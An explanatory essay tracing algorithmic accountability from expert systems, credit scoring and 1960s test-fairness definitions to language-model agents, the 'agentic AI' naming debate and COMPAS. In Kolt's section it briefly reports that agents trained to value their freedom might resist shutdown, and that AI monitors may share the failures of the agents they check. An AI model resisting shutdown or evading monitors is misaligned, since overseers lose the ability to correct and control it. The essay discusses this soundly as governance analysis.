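# Findings from earlier work on algorithmic accountability that returned under newer AI labels

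## Four earlier bodies of work and the labels that followed

Algorithmic accountability is work on making those who build or use decision systems answer for the systems' effects. It uses tests, audits, explanation, law and redress (a way for people harmed by a system to get a correction or compensation). The term was in public use by 2013, but the problems are older. Psychologists were arguing about unfair test scores in the 1960s, and in the 1970s researchers were trying to make medical programs show the reasons for their advice. Many of these problems have come up again with language models and AI agents, usually under other names. It is often unclear whether people working on them now are applying the old findings, repeating them without knowing it, or facing something different.

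A language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict what text comes next. With further training it can answer questions, write computer code and hold a conversation. An AI agent is a system, now usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools. It might search the web, edit a file or place an order, then use the result to choose its next step. Because an agent takes actions itself, sometimes over hundreds of steps that nobody watches, it is harder to say who should have checked what than when a bank acts on a single credit score.

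### The earlier work

Expert systems were the leading form of applied AI in the 1970s and 1980s. Programmers interviewed specialists and wrote down their knowledge as if-then rules, which the program chained together to give advice on new cases. MYCIN, from Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on antibiotics for severe infections. XCON, at the Digital Equipment Corporation from 1980, checked and completed customers' computer orders. The builders wanted to know whether a program could match a specialist's judgement, and whether it could give its user reasons good enough to act on. By the late 1980s there was also a legal literature on who should pay if a medical program malfunctioned.

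Credit scoring relies on statistics instead of specialists' rules. A lender looks at past borrowers, finds which facts on the application form went along with repayment, assigns points to each fact, and lends to new applicants whose total is above a cut-off. The American firm Fair, Isaac began selling such scorecards in the late 1950s. Schools and employers were already using test scores similarly, to predict grades or performance at work. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, psychologists tried to define what made a test fair to two groups with different average scores. Congress extended the legal question to lending in 1974, when it barred lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and it added race two years later. In both credit scoring and testing, the basic question was whether the same score meant the same thing for different groups.

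A recommender system predicts what a person will want from the past choices of that person and similar people. GroupLens, a 1994 research system, did this for Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. Readers rated articles, and the software predicted how a reader would rate an unread article from the ratings of people who had tended to agree with that reader. Shops, video sites and social networks later adopted the approach, and search engines face the related task of ranking pages. Early researchers mostly asked how accurate the predictions were. Others came to ask what happens to users, and to public debate, when a company optimises a proxy objective, a measurable quantity such as clicks that stands in for what people want. Lucas Introna and Helen Nissenbaum wrote about the politics of search engines in 2000, in an essay reprinted in the anthology *Computer Ethics*. By 2021 there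 were enough outside tests of such systems for a literature review, *Problematic Machine Behavior*, whose opening examples include whether YouTube's recommender elevates extremist videos and whether Google's search favours certain news outlets.

Law on automated decisions developed somewhat separately because it mainly concerned government offices, where systems typically calculate benefits, issue fines or select people for fraud checks. A French statute of 1978 barred public bodies and private firms from judging a person's behaviour solely on the basis of an automated profile. The European Union put a similar rule into its data protection directive of 1995 and then into the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. *What to account for when accounting for algorithms* (Wieringa, 2020) brought much of this work together in a review of 242 articles from 2008 to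 2018. It includes a distinction between three kinds of bureaucracy by the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis. In a "street-level" bureaucracy the official has wide discretion, in a "screen-level" one the computer system narrows that discretion, and in a "system-level" one, as Wieringa puts it, the system has replaced the official entirely. Lawyers wanted to know when an office may replace its officials in this way, and what the person affected by a decision can then demand.

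### From computer ethics to agentic AI

None of these researchers thought of their work as "algorithmic accountability", and the later labels overlap more than they replace one another. Walter Maner, who taught medical ethics at Old Dominion University, proposed "computer ethics" in 1976 for problems that computers aggravate, transform or create. His colleague Deborah Johnson agreed that computers gave old problems "a new twist" but denied that they created wholly new ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics* traces the "uniqueness debate", a long series of publications, to their conversations. The debate was an early version of the dispute about AI labels, and neither side won it outright.

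Accountability became a prominent theme of this field in the mid-1990s. *Accountability and computer decision systems* (Johnson and Mulvey, 1995) examined whether designers are responsible for all the uses of what they create. In 1996, Nissenbaum published an essay on accountability and, with Batya Friedman, a paper on bias in computer systems. The name of the wider field kept changing, first to "information ethics" and then to "digital ethics". Müller argues in *The History of Digital Ethics* that this is partly because "computer ethics" suited an age when computers were large visible boxes, and sounds dated now that processors are inside everything.

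Journalism did much to bring the term "algorithmic accountability" into early use. The mathbabe blog post *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting* (2013) announced a panel on the subject at Columbia's journalism school on 5 December, centered on a draft by Nicholas Diakopoulos. In the finished report, *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting* (2014), Diakopoulos proposed that reporters investigate closed systems by reverse engineering them, which means studying how their outputs change with their inputs. Lawyers and social scientists soon used the term too. *The Second Wave of Algorithmic Accountability*, an essay from the LPE Project, a network of legal scholars, distinguishes a "first wave" of work on improving existing systems, for example by making facial recognition equally accurate for minorities, from a "second wave" on whether anyone should be using them at all.

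Computer scientists got their own label about a year after the Columbia panel, when Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas organised a workshop called *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* on 12 December 2014. In machine learning, a program derives its rules from data instead of receiving them from a programmer. The workshop's abstract at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, called for formal definitions of fairness and practical ways to test whether a system complies with a policy. The ACM FAccT conference grew out of that workshop and several others, including one on recommender systems. It first met in February 2018 under the name FAT* and took its present name in early 2020.

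"AI safety" and "alignment" spread in the same years among mostly different people. AI safety concerns failures and control of capable systems, and alignment is the narrower problem of getting a system to pursue what its designers or users intend. *AI safety* (2020), a quantitative review of the field, cites works such as *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016) and *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). The worry dates back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good was writing about an "ultraintelligent machine". In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) gave separate histories of AI safety, fair machine learning and human-in-the-loop autonomy (robots and similar systems that must work around people). They identified the central danger as extinction for AI safety, inequality for fair machine learning and accidents for human-in-the-loop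 autonomy, and they called the three fields "siloed". Some writers did work on both fairness and safety, as the title of *The Challenge of Value Alignment: from Fairer Algorithms to AI Safety* (2021) suggests.

"Responsible AI", the title of a 2019 book by the computer scientist Virginia Dignum, is a looser label, which companies and governments use for almost any effort to build AI with care. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) lists it and algorithmic accountability as keywords for AI ethics, the community concerned with fairness and present harms. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) cites a wider range of work, from the FAccT conference to *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of language models as possible insider threats.

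The newest label is "agentic AI", for systems built around AI agents. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) still cites older work, including Wieringa's review and a well-known paper on trade-offs in fair risk scores, as well as recent work on how users get past a language model's safety training.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers, in 1996 and 2022

Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) argued that when computers take over important functions, nobody answers for a growing number of harms, and it named four barriers to accountability that cause this. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote with three others, re-examined the same four barriers for machine learning.

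The first barrier is "many hands". When many people contribute to a system, the person whose act most visibly preceded the harm is often not the one who made the decisive choice. The classic case is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists software errors, inadequate testing, bad interface design and poor follow-up of accident reports among the causes, perhaps none of which would have been fatal alone. Cooper and colleagues observed that in machine learning, one group may frame the problem and choose the data, another may train the model and a third may monitor it. Many developers also start from a model trained by another company, which is itself the product of many hands. The problem applies at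 least as strongly to an AI agent, whose operator may rent the language model from one firm and connect it to the tools of several others.

"Bugs" are a barrier to accountability when developers treat errors as a natural hazard of software for which nobody is to blame. Cooper and colleagues found that machine learning has changed this barrier. A programming error in 1996 was, at least in principle, a mistake that someone could find and fix. A learned model makes some errors by its nature, and a perfect record on its training data is usually suspect because the model has probably memorised the data. This makes the excuse more plausible. If a system for detecting skin cancer is right 94% of the time, as its developers promised, they can describe any missed tumour as one of the expected errors.

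The third barrier, blaming the computer, is closely related. Nissenbaum compared it to blaming the bullet in a shooting, because the bullet helps cause the harm but intends nothing. Cooper and colleagues added that a mathematical guarantee can also serve as the scapegoat. The 94% results from choices, including the decision that 94% was good enough, yet a developer can present it as a fixed property of the machine. They objected to the phrase "accountable algorithms" because it too puts the duty to answer on the software instead of on its developers, owners or operators.

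The last barrier is ownership without liability. Software firms claimed strong property rights in their products while using licence terms to disclaim responsibility for what the products did. Cooper and colleagues wrote that by 2022 firms were also citing trade secrets to keep out independent auditors, and some makers of automated devices were shifting blame to the human user. Cooper and colleagues favoured strict liability as one remedy. Under strict liability, a victim need not prove fault, and whoever was best placed to prevent the harm pays for it.

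Cooper and colleagues also added a definition of accountability, which the 1996 essay lacked. They took it from Bovens's work on government, in which an actor owes an explanation to a "forum" (a court, a regulator, a journalist) that can question the actor, pass judgement and perhaps impose consequences. This turns "who is to blame?" into more answerable questions about who owes an account, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. The argument is conceptual and rests on illustrative cases, not on a count of how often the barriers let someone escape accountability. The paper also includes a counterexample to its pessimism. Researchers could have dismissed discriminatory outputs as bugs or as an inherent feature of machine learning, but they mostly looked for ways to correct them.

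### Rediscovery, transfer and resemblance

The 2022 paper is a clear case of transfer because its authors credited the earlier finding and checked where it still held for a new kind of system. Rediscovery means reaching an earlier finding again without using the earlier work. Maner did this in 1976, proposing the new field without knowing that the mathematician Norbert Wiener had set out many of the ethical problems of computing in books from 1948 onwards. Wiener had never named the subject, which may have made his work harder to find.

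A resemblance is a similarity too loose for the old finding to apply. The word "autonomy" can make the finding seem to apply anyway, because its meaning differs between fields. In moral philosophy it can mean acting on one's own authentic thoughts and motives, and philosophers tie responsibility to it. In computer science, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it tends to mean that a robot or program can do complex tasks for long periods without a human in the loop. A conclusion about the responsibility of autonomous people therefore doesn't apply to a robot or program merely because both are called autonomous.

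Each of these verdicts depends on whether the old finding holds for the new system and whether the later researchers used the earlier work. The first question often has to be answered separately for each part of a finding. Nissenbaum's point that people use "bugs" as an excuse applies quite well to machine learning, but the obvious remedy of finding the faulty line of code and holding its author accountable does not, because there may be no such line.

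Answering the second question depends mostly on citations, which are imperfect evidence. A paper can cite an earlier work without using it, and a researcher can pick up an idea from colleagues without learning where it came from. Similar titles are even weaker evidence. *Communications of the ACM* published Johnson and Mulvey's article and, twenty-one years later, Diakopoulos (2016), *Accountability in algorithmic decision making*. The two titles are nearly the same, but that alone doesn't show whether the later article drew on the earlier one.

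## Three views of what the new labels do

Much of the recent argument about new labels concerns "agentic AI". Some computer scientists think it is a new name for something the field has studied since the 1990s, and that people who adopt the name without reading the older literature will miss answers it already contains. Others think the old methods fail on systems built on language models, whatever those systems are called. A third view, from sociology and philosophy, is that renaming and repetition are a normal part of research, or persist because somebody benefits. Few writers on the subject hold only one of these views.

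### Old problems, renamed

In 1990s computer science, an intelligent agent was a program that perceived its surroundings and acted on them to meet its goals, without a person directing each step. A multi-agent system contained several such programs, which could cooperate or compete. In *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, Botti (2025) argued that "agentic AI" and "multiagentic AI" are just new names for intelligent agents and multi-agent systems.

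Botti started from the properties that researchers in the 1990s used to tell an agent from an ordinary program. An agent works without direct supervision, responds to changes around it, takes the initiative towards its goals, and deals with other agents or people. Botti then looked at how companies explain the new term, "agentic AI". IBM describes agentic AI as the framework and AI agents as its building blocks. In its example of a smart home, an overall system coordinates separate agents for the thermostat, the lights and the appliances to save energy. Botti pointed out that this is simply a multi-agent system, a topic researchers had already covered well.

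Botti's larger worry is about methods. In the 1990s, researchers designed shared languages so that programs by different developers could work together. Each message in these languages has a type, so the receiving program can tell a question from a statement or an offer. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents began issuing communication standards in 1996. Later work on "agreement technologies" gave agents that represent different people ways to negotiate, argue for a position, and use another agent's reputation to decide whether to deal with it. Botti thinks that by 2010 researchers had partly solved how to coordinate many agents.

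Today's agents mostly exchange messages in ordinary language, and developers have released dozens of toolkits that often don't work with one another. Botti expects these developers to rediscover the need for structured messages, but sees some progress, such as the Model Context Protocol, a standard from the AI company Anthropic for connecting AI assistants to outside systems.

Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, made the comparison more systematically by listing ten concepts from multi-agent research and marking how far current agentic systems use each one. They judged six to be missing or nearly so, including negotiation, reputation, voting and social norms. They found the other four, including communication and joint planning, only in a weak or improvised form.

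In one of their examples, someone wants to avoid a visitor who is coming to the university tomorrow, and has a software agent ask the host's agent when the visitor will arrive. If the host's agent doesn't know, it should not try to find out, because asking the visitor and explaining who wanted to know would be awkward. Traditional agent systems can make this clear because they have one type of request for "tell me if you can look it up" and another for "find out for me". The two can look identical in ordinary English, so a language model has to guess which one the sender meant.

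These authors helped to produce the older work, so they know it well and have an interest in seeing others use it. Botti co-wrote some of the literature on agreement technologies, and the Dignums have published models of how roles and norms can govern agents. Dignum and Dignum blame their own community as well as newcomers, writing that it "has failed to communicate and leverage their own work".

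Their case is weaker on whether the old answers would still work. Neither paper takes a failure of a current agent and shows that an older method would have prevented it. Some of the comparisons are also too harsh. Dignum and Dignum wrote that most agentic systems keep no memory of past dealings, whereas Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, described several designs that store and retrieve past experience. (Such a store isn't a reputation system, though it could be the start of one.)

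Dignum and Dignum acknowledged a deeper difficulty. Many of the old methods assume that an agent's beliefs, goals and commitments exist as separate pieces of data. A programmer can then check whether an action serves a goal, or specify when the agent should give up. A language model has no such records, so an agent built on one might book an appointment with somebody else if the person it should meet is unavailable. Dignum and Dignum therefore suggested starting with a traditional agent and using a language model to fill in specific parts, such as the practical details of a complex action. This would change the new system to suit the old methods, and would probably make it less flexible. Botti regards flexibility as the real advance, because a language model can break down an arbitrary instruction into steps, while many older agents only had a fixed library of plans.

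### New systems, broken methods

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, offered a way to say what is new without deciding whether a given program "is" an agent. They named four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- Underspecification: how far the system can accomplish a goal without anyone specifying how.
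- Directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world without a human mediating or intervening.
- Goal-directedness: how far it acts as if its designers had built or trained it for a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning: how far its design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long period.

Chan and colleagues used a literature review as an example. With a search engine, the user types the queries, chooses what to read, follows up the references and writes the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic and does the rest itself, and the user may not be able to specify which papers count as relevant. By contrast, many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but their actions affect only the product they are making. Chan and colleagues called such robots autonomous but denied that they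 have agency.

They knew the earlier accountability literature and disagreed with part of it. They cited Nissenbaum's 1996 essay and its 2022 sequel, but wanted to keep agency separate from the barrier to accountability called "bugs", because a system can pursue its objective in a way nobody foresaw even when the code has no mistakes. They thought Wieringa's description of algorithms as basically instructions to a computer missed this. They insisted, however, that none of this moves responsibility from people to the system.

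Chan and colleagues called their paper a continuation of research on automated decision-making, the use of software to make or largely settle decisions about people. Unlike earlier researchers, they focused on systems that receive a task without low-level instructions and on systems that act over long periods in open-ended surroundings. They wrote that earlier work had not concentrated on such systems because hardly any were in wide public use. That explanation was soon out of date, as OpenAI released Operator, an agent that could order groceries and book flights through a web browser, in January 2025.

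The four characteristics describe a difference of degree and don't by themselves show that any old method fails. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, argued that the usual remedies for what economists call the principal-agent problem may not carry over to AI agents. In that problem, a principal, such as a company's shareholders, delegates work to an agent, such as its chief executive, who knows more about the work and may want different things. Kolt described the resulting problems as "evergreen" and found versions of them in AI agents, which may have information that their users lack or hand part of the job to other agents.

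The usual way to influence a human agent in advance is to offer a bonus or threaten a penalty. This works on people who want money, and an AI agent doesn't want money by default. A developer could perhaps train it to care about its own resources, but that would create the conflict of interest that the law is meant to prevent. Kolt added that AI agents often fail because they lack competence. If a customer service agent gives wrong information about company policy in an unfamiliar situation, a better incentive scheme won't help.

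Monitoring has always been difficult because people often hire an agent for expertise they lack, so they can't fully judge the work. Kolt expects it to be harder with AI agents that work at superhuman speed and scale, or take actions no human would think of. It is also odd to rely on human checkers for a system meant to outperform humans. Developers can use other AI agents as monitors, but those may fail in the same ways.

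Punishing an agent afterwards has similar problems. Fines and disgrace don't deter a program that values neither money nor reputation. Switching the agent off may be expensive if a business depends on it. Developers could train an agent to value its freedom, so that losing it would be a punishment, but this might also give the agent a reason to resist being shut down.

Kolt bases this argument on how the remedies work, and writes only that they "might not" be effective. The article also notes growing but still limited evidence that some AI agents pursue something like self-interest, which makes the contrast with human agents less sharp. Kolt also proposed allocating liability among the people and companies that design, operate and use agents. Fines can deter a company even if they don't deter its software, so remedies that act directly on the agent seem much less promising than those that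 act on the people behind it.

Permissions are a more concrete case. Phone systems have mainly asked users for access to their data either once, when they install an app, or each time the app needs something. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* that both methods suit agents badly and that permission management needs to be "designed anew". Asking at installation relies on the developer knowing which data the program will need, but an agent often works that out during the task. Asking each time is tolerable for a handful of requests, but an agent booking a flight might need a name, a birth date, travel dates and a credit card, and constant interruptions would defeat the purpose of using it.

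Wu and colleagues proposed an assistant that learns a user's preferences and then decides on the user's behalf. They showed 205 people a series of scenarios, asked which data they would share, and used the answers to build a model that predicts such decisions. The model was right 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time when it answered only the cases it was most confident about. With no record of a user's past decisions, it was still right 66.9% of the time. Overall, about one prediction in seven was wrong, which is a lot if the data include medical or financial details.

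The new design also draws heavily on older work. Part of the model predicts one person's choices from those of people with similar preferences, as GroupLens did in 1994. Wu and colleagues cited earlier attempts to predict permissions on phones and voice assistants, and called fatigue with permission requests a long-known problem. They argued that the earlier predictors can't cope with the range of data that agents handle, since notable studies of older assistants covered only 15 types. They used what they knew from older systems both to justify replacing the earlier models and to decide what to build next.

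### Renaming as normal, or as useful

The sociologist Robert Merton used "multiples" for discoveries that several people make independently and "singletons" for those that only one person makes. In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961), he argued that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples and that singletons are what need a special explanation, though people had usually treated multiples as the curiosity. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives the example of Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries stayed unknown after his death until others made them again. According to John Hedley Brooke, Merton also took scientists' concern to be first as a sign that many singletons would have been multiples if one person had not published before the others finished.

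The idea that people keep making the same discoveries was apparently itself discovered repeatedly. Two other sociologists compiled a list of about 150 multiples in 1922, and Merton (1963) observed that historians, inventors, lawyers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all called attention to the pattern.

If Merton is right, it is unsurprising that two groups working on similar software find similar solutions, even if neither was careless. But the theory fits Cavendish's case better than that of multi-agent systems. Cavendish's successors could not have known about his unpublished findings, whereas research on multi-agent systems appeared in journals and at conferences for decades before developers built agents on language models. Merton's theory explains why a second discovery was likely, but not why the first went unread. It is also hard to refute, because its defenders can always say that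 others would have made a discovery if one person had not made it first.

Merton's idea of "obliteration by incorporation" bears more directly on missing citations. It describes what happens when an idea becomes so familiar that people stop citing its source and eventually forget that it had one. "Role model" and "self-fulfilling prophecy" are Merton's own phrases, and few people who use them mention Merton. Similarly, a programmer who writes a loop in which a model observes, plans and acts may be using 1990s agent research without having heard of it. Merton also warned of the opposite mistake, reading a modern idea into an older work that doesn't contain it. Anyone who matches new terms to old ones, as Botti does, runs some risk of this.

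In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) were much warier of new vocabulary. Polysemy, where one word has several related meanings, is usually harmless. They called it strategic when the ambiguity gives speakers an advantage, for example because the public hears a striking claim while experts hear a modest one. If someone objects to the striking claim, the speaker can retreat to the technical definition. They named this practice "glosslighting", and it can occur without any intent to deceive, as long as the misunderstanding was foreseeable and institutions reward the people who use the term.

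LaCroix and colleagues gave "artificial intelligence" as an early example. John McCarthy coined the term in 1955 to attract attention and money for a summer workshop and to set the work apart from Norbert Wiener's cybernetics. A more recent example is "alignment", which suggests harmony with human values to the public, although researchers often work with a narrow stand-in, such as a model of which answers people prefer. LaCroix and colleagues noted that developers of rule-based systems would have called the unwanted behaviour now called misalignment a bug.

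A word can also stay the same while people's attitude to what it describes changes. LaCroix and colleagues found "hallucination" in work on text processing from 1982, well before the 2015 blog post to which popular accounts trace its use in AI. The 1982 author used it for completely mistaken analyses that came with no sign of being wrong, and thought it would probably be better for the system to produce nothing in such cases. In image processing, researchers used the word in 1985 and 1999 for invented detail that was sometimes useful.

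In this account, terms like these survive because they help people in different jobs. Researchers can signal novelty, companies can distinguish their products, journalists get a story, and investors get a sense of growth. This is plausible, but LaCroix and colleagues argued from examples and from the philosophy of language. They didn't test whether a proposal for an "agentic" system raises more money than the same proposal for a "multi-agent" one. They recommended plain technical language and credited Drew McDermott with similar advice in the 1970s. McDermott complained about programmers who named parts of their programs UNDERSTAND or GOAL, and he suggested meaningless labels such as G0034 instead.

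LaCroix and colleagues also agree with much of what Botti wrote. They described an "agentic" system as a loop that generates text, calls tools, stores the results and repeats, and they considered it new mostly in name. But this description leaves out how much the model inside the loop can do, which is where Botti thinks the advance lies.

### What the disagreement turns on

Bădică and colleagues combined two of the views more openly than anyone else. They agreed with Botti that "agentic" is a buzzword for an established field, but they also called the arrival of language models a paradigm shift. To explain the shift, they compared language models with expert systems. A developer could add a fact to the store of rules in a program like MYCIN, and the program would use it in every later answer. A language model has no such store, so if a user types that Google has a new chief executive, the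 model can use this in the current conversation but not in the next user's. Retraining the model is the closest thing to a lasting correction, but it is slow and expensive.

Whether the later problem is the same as the earlier one depends on how broadly one describes it. People still want to know what a system treats as true and to correct it when it is wrong, but they can no longer do so by reading and editing a list of rules. Botti mostly compares problems and Kolt mostly compares remedies, so they disagree less than it first seems. Making progress requires identifying what made a particular finding true of the older system and checking whether the newer one has that feature.

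It is also disputed whether later researchers knew about the earlier work. Botti and the Dignums infer that they did not, largely from what is missing in current systems and from how people talk about them. But a developer might know about reputation systems and decide not to build one, and researchers may absorb an idea without citing its source. Chan and colleagues and Wu and colleagues clearly knew a good deal of the older research in their areas. Counting which papers researchers cite, and how old those papers are, can give a broader picture than a few examples. One stated aim of the Science Citation Index, a database that records which papers cite which, was to catch unwitting duplication.

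Botti fears that the loss of earlier findings will lead developers to repeat old mistakes and redo finished work, though neither Botti nor the Dignums estimated how much of this has happened. Someone who follows Merton might expect the harm to be modest in many cases, and an independent repetition can even help check the original result. LaCroix and colleagues were mainly concerned with harm to members of the public and policymakers who trust a system too much because of what people call it. The harm also depends on the finding. A team that reinvents a message format loses some months of its own time, whereas a team that repeats a known mistake about permissions may expose the private data of everyone who uses its agent.

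## Fairness measures, from school tests and credit scores to language models

Old and new work on fairness in prediction is easier to compare than work on most topics, because many of the definitions are equations. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, checked whether the definitions that psychologists proposed between 1966 and 1976 match those that computer scientists have proposed since 2011.

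The two sets are easy to compare because a test works much like a simple predictive model. Each question is an input, and the score, usually a weighted sum of the answers, is used to predict an outcome such as college grades.

### From Cleary to Petersen and Novick

T. Anne Cleary, who worked for the Educational Testing Service, gave the first quantitative definition of test bias in 1966. It uses the single straight line that best predicts all students' college grades from their test scores. Cleary called a test biased for a group if this line's predictions for its members are consistently too high or too low, and thought "unfair" might fit particularly well when they are too low. Cleary then compared scores on the SAT, an American college entrance exam, with grades at three state-supported colleges and found little evidence of bias. Later, larger studies found that the SAT predicted better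 grades for black students than they got. This doesn't rule out bias against them in the test because, as Hutchinson and Mitchell pointed out, the grades could be more biased than the test.

Robert Guion, writing about hiring in the same year, started from individuals and argued that people with equal probabilities of success in a job should have equal probabilities of getting it. He saw a problem with this, because an employer can find out whether someone it hired succeeded, but nobody can observe a probability of success.

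Robert Thorndike objected to Cleary's approach in 1971. When groups have different base rates (the share of a group that has the outcome, here success), a single prediction line can produce more wrongful rejections in one group than in another. Thorndike wanted the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed to be the same for each group. If half of one group and a fifth of another would succeed, an employer could hire a quarter of the first and a tenth of the second. Meeting this standard may require a different cut-off for each group. Thorndike thus judged fairness by how a test was used, whereas Cleary had treated it as a property of the test itself.

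Nancy Cole's 1973 definition of fairness required that people who would succeed have the same chance of selection whatever their group. That chance is the true positive rate (TPR). In the same year, Robert Linn described the reverse condition, that the same share of the people selected from each group should go on to succeed. This share is the positive predictive value (PPV). In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick extended both conditions to rejection. They added to Cole's condition that people who would fail should have the same chance of rejection in each group, and to Linn's that the same share of the rejected people in each group should be ones who would have failed. Linn, Petersen and Novick were describing possible definitions, and none of them recommended these ones.

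### Darlington's four correlations

Richard Darlington found a way in 1971 to put several definitions on one scale. A correlation measures how closely two quantities go together, from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear link. Darlington took the correlation between group and outcome and the correlation between test and outcome as given. Each definition then yields a different answer to how strongly test scores may correlate with group membership. Suppose that group and outcome have a correlation of 0.2, and test and outcome have a correlation of 0.5:

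- Cleary's criterion gives 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. Once a college knows a student's score, knowing the student's group doesn't improve the prediction.
- Thorndike's gives 0.2. Scores have exactly as strong a link with group as the outcome has.
- A third criterion gives 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Among people with the same outcome, scores have no further link with group.
- The last gives 0, so scores have no correlation with group at all.

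With the numbers above, no test can satisfy two of these criteria at once. The gap between the first and third is large and grows as the test gets worse. Under Cleary's criterion, this mediocre test can correlate with group twice as strongly as real performance does. If the test's correlation with the outcome fell to 0.2, its permitted correlation with group would rise to 1, and below 0.2 no test could pass. Under the third criterion, a worse test must correlate less with group.

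Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's criteria agree only if the test predicts the outcome perfectly or if group and outcome are uncorrelated. Thorndike's figure is the geometric mean of those given by the first and third of Darlington's definitions, so it always lies between them, but Darlington warned that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody". Hutchinson and Mitchell believe that restating the definitions as correlations works only if group, score and outcome together follow a bell-shaped distribution, which real data may not do.

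### Why the work stalled

Petersen and Novick's article led a special issue of the *Journal of Educational Measurement* in March 1976. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, research on quantitative definitions of test fairness seems to have stopped immediately afterwards. Researchers had several conflicting definitions and no agreed way to choose between them. Linn wrote that year that "values are implicit in the models", and John Hunter and Frank Schmidt traced the definitions to rival ethical positions, such as individualism and proportional representation.

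Some researchers had tried to include value judgments in the calculation. Darlington suggested that people choosing a test should first state how much accuracy they would give up for a more diverse intake, and then pick the best test by that standard. Petersen and Novick thought that definitions based on group parity could justify the discrimination they were meant to correct. They preferred to assign a value to each possible result, with a high value for reducing disadvantage, and to maximise the expected total, though someone still has to choose those values.

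In 1981 the US Employment Service began to rank job applicants only against others of their own ethnic group, and Congress banned this "race-norming" in 1991. In American hiring today, both separate cut-offs of Thorndike's kind and machine-learning methods that adjust a model's outputs by group would probably meet the same legal objection.

A narrower method, differential item functioning, lasted much better. Janice Scheuneman introduced it in 1979 to check, one question at a time, whether people of the same ability have the same chance of answering correctly, whatever their group. Test makers generally use the total score to measure ability, so they don't need to wait years for data on later success. They still use the method to find questions to inspect and perhaps remove. In 2019 Hutchinson and Mitchell knew of no counterpart in machine learning. They suggested one for loans, which would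 compare the incomes of different groups among people with the same predicted chance of repaying.

In a 2001 review of the field, Cole and Michael Zieky called the results of the early research "ultimately disappointing" because it had produced no generally agreed way to decide whether a test was fair and "no broad technical solutions". They also criticised their own profession for generally not acting strongly against the misuse of test scores, which they said was the public's main worry. Hutchinson and Mitchell explain the decline similarly. They think the research became less connected to the practical needs of politics and law as it concentrated on identifying fairness unambiguously. This is plausible, but it is based on what a few participants wrote, not on a study of why people left the field.

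### The same definitions in machine learning

Machine learning researchers now sort most definitions of group fairness into three families. Independence requires decisions or scores to be unrelated to group membership. Separation requires this only among people with the same actual outcome. Sufficiency requires actual outcomes to be unrelated to group membership among people who received the same score or decision. The table shows where the older definitions fit among these families, according to Hutchinson and Mitchell.

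| Earlier definition | Name in machine learning | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Guion (1966) | Individual fairness | Special case |
| Cleary (1966) | Sufficiency | Same only if it holds for all groups and the data are bell-shaped |
| Thorndike (1971) | No common name | None found |
| Darlington's third criterion (1971) | Separation | Same only for bell-shaped data |
| Darlington's fourth criterion (1971) | Independence, or demographic parity | Same only for bell-shaped data |
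| Cole (1973) | Equality of opportunity | Identical |
| Linn (1973) | Predictive parity | Identical |
| Petersen and Novick (1976), extending Cole | Equalised odds, a form of separation | Identical |
| Petersen and Novick (1976), extending Linn | Sufficiency | Identical |

Later researchers seem most likely to have rediscovered the central definitions. Moritz Hardt and two co-authors published "equality of opportunity" in 2016, 43 years after Cole, and it is hard to explain why researchers would give identical equations new names if they knew the old ones. Still, the matching equations don't show what the later researchers had read. Researchers began to credit the earlier work soon after Hutchinson and Mitchell's comparison. Caton and Haas began their survey for newcomers, *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020), with the research of the 1960s and 1970s. They also wrote that there was no universal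 measure of fairness and no clear guidance on which measures were best, which is very close to what Cole and Zieky had concluded 19 years earlier.

The conflict between definitions came back too. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They reported that it wrongly marked black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The program's maker replied that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups. Alexandra Chouldechova (2017) showed why both statements could be true. For any group with base rate p,

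false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

where the false positive rate is the share of people *without* the outcome whom the program flags anyway. So if two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

A hypothetical program has a PPV and TPR of 0.8 for two groups of 1,000 people, whose base rates are 0.5 and 0.2. In the first group, 500 people will reoffend and the program flags 400 of them. Since only 80% of its flags are right, it must flag 500 people in total, including 100 of the 500 who won't reoffend, for a false positive rate of 0.20. In the second group, it correctly flags 160 of the 200 who will reoffend and wrongly flags 40 of the 800 who won't, for a rate of 0.05. Someone who won't reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be labeled high-risk in the first group as in the second.

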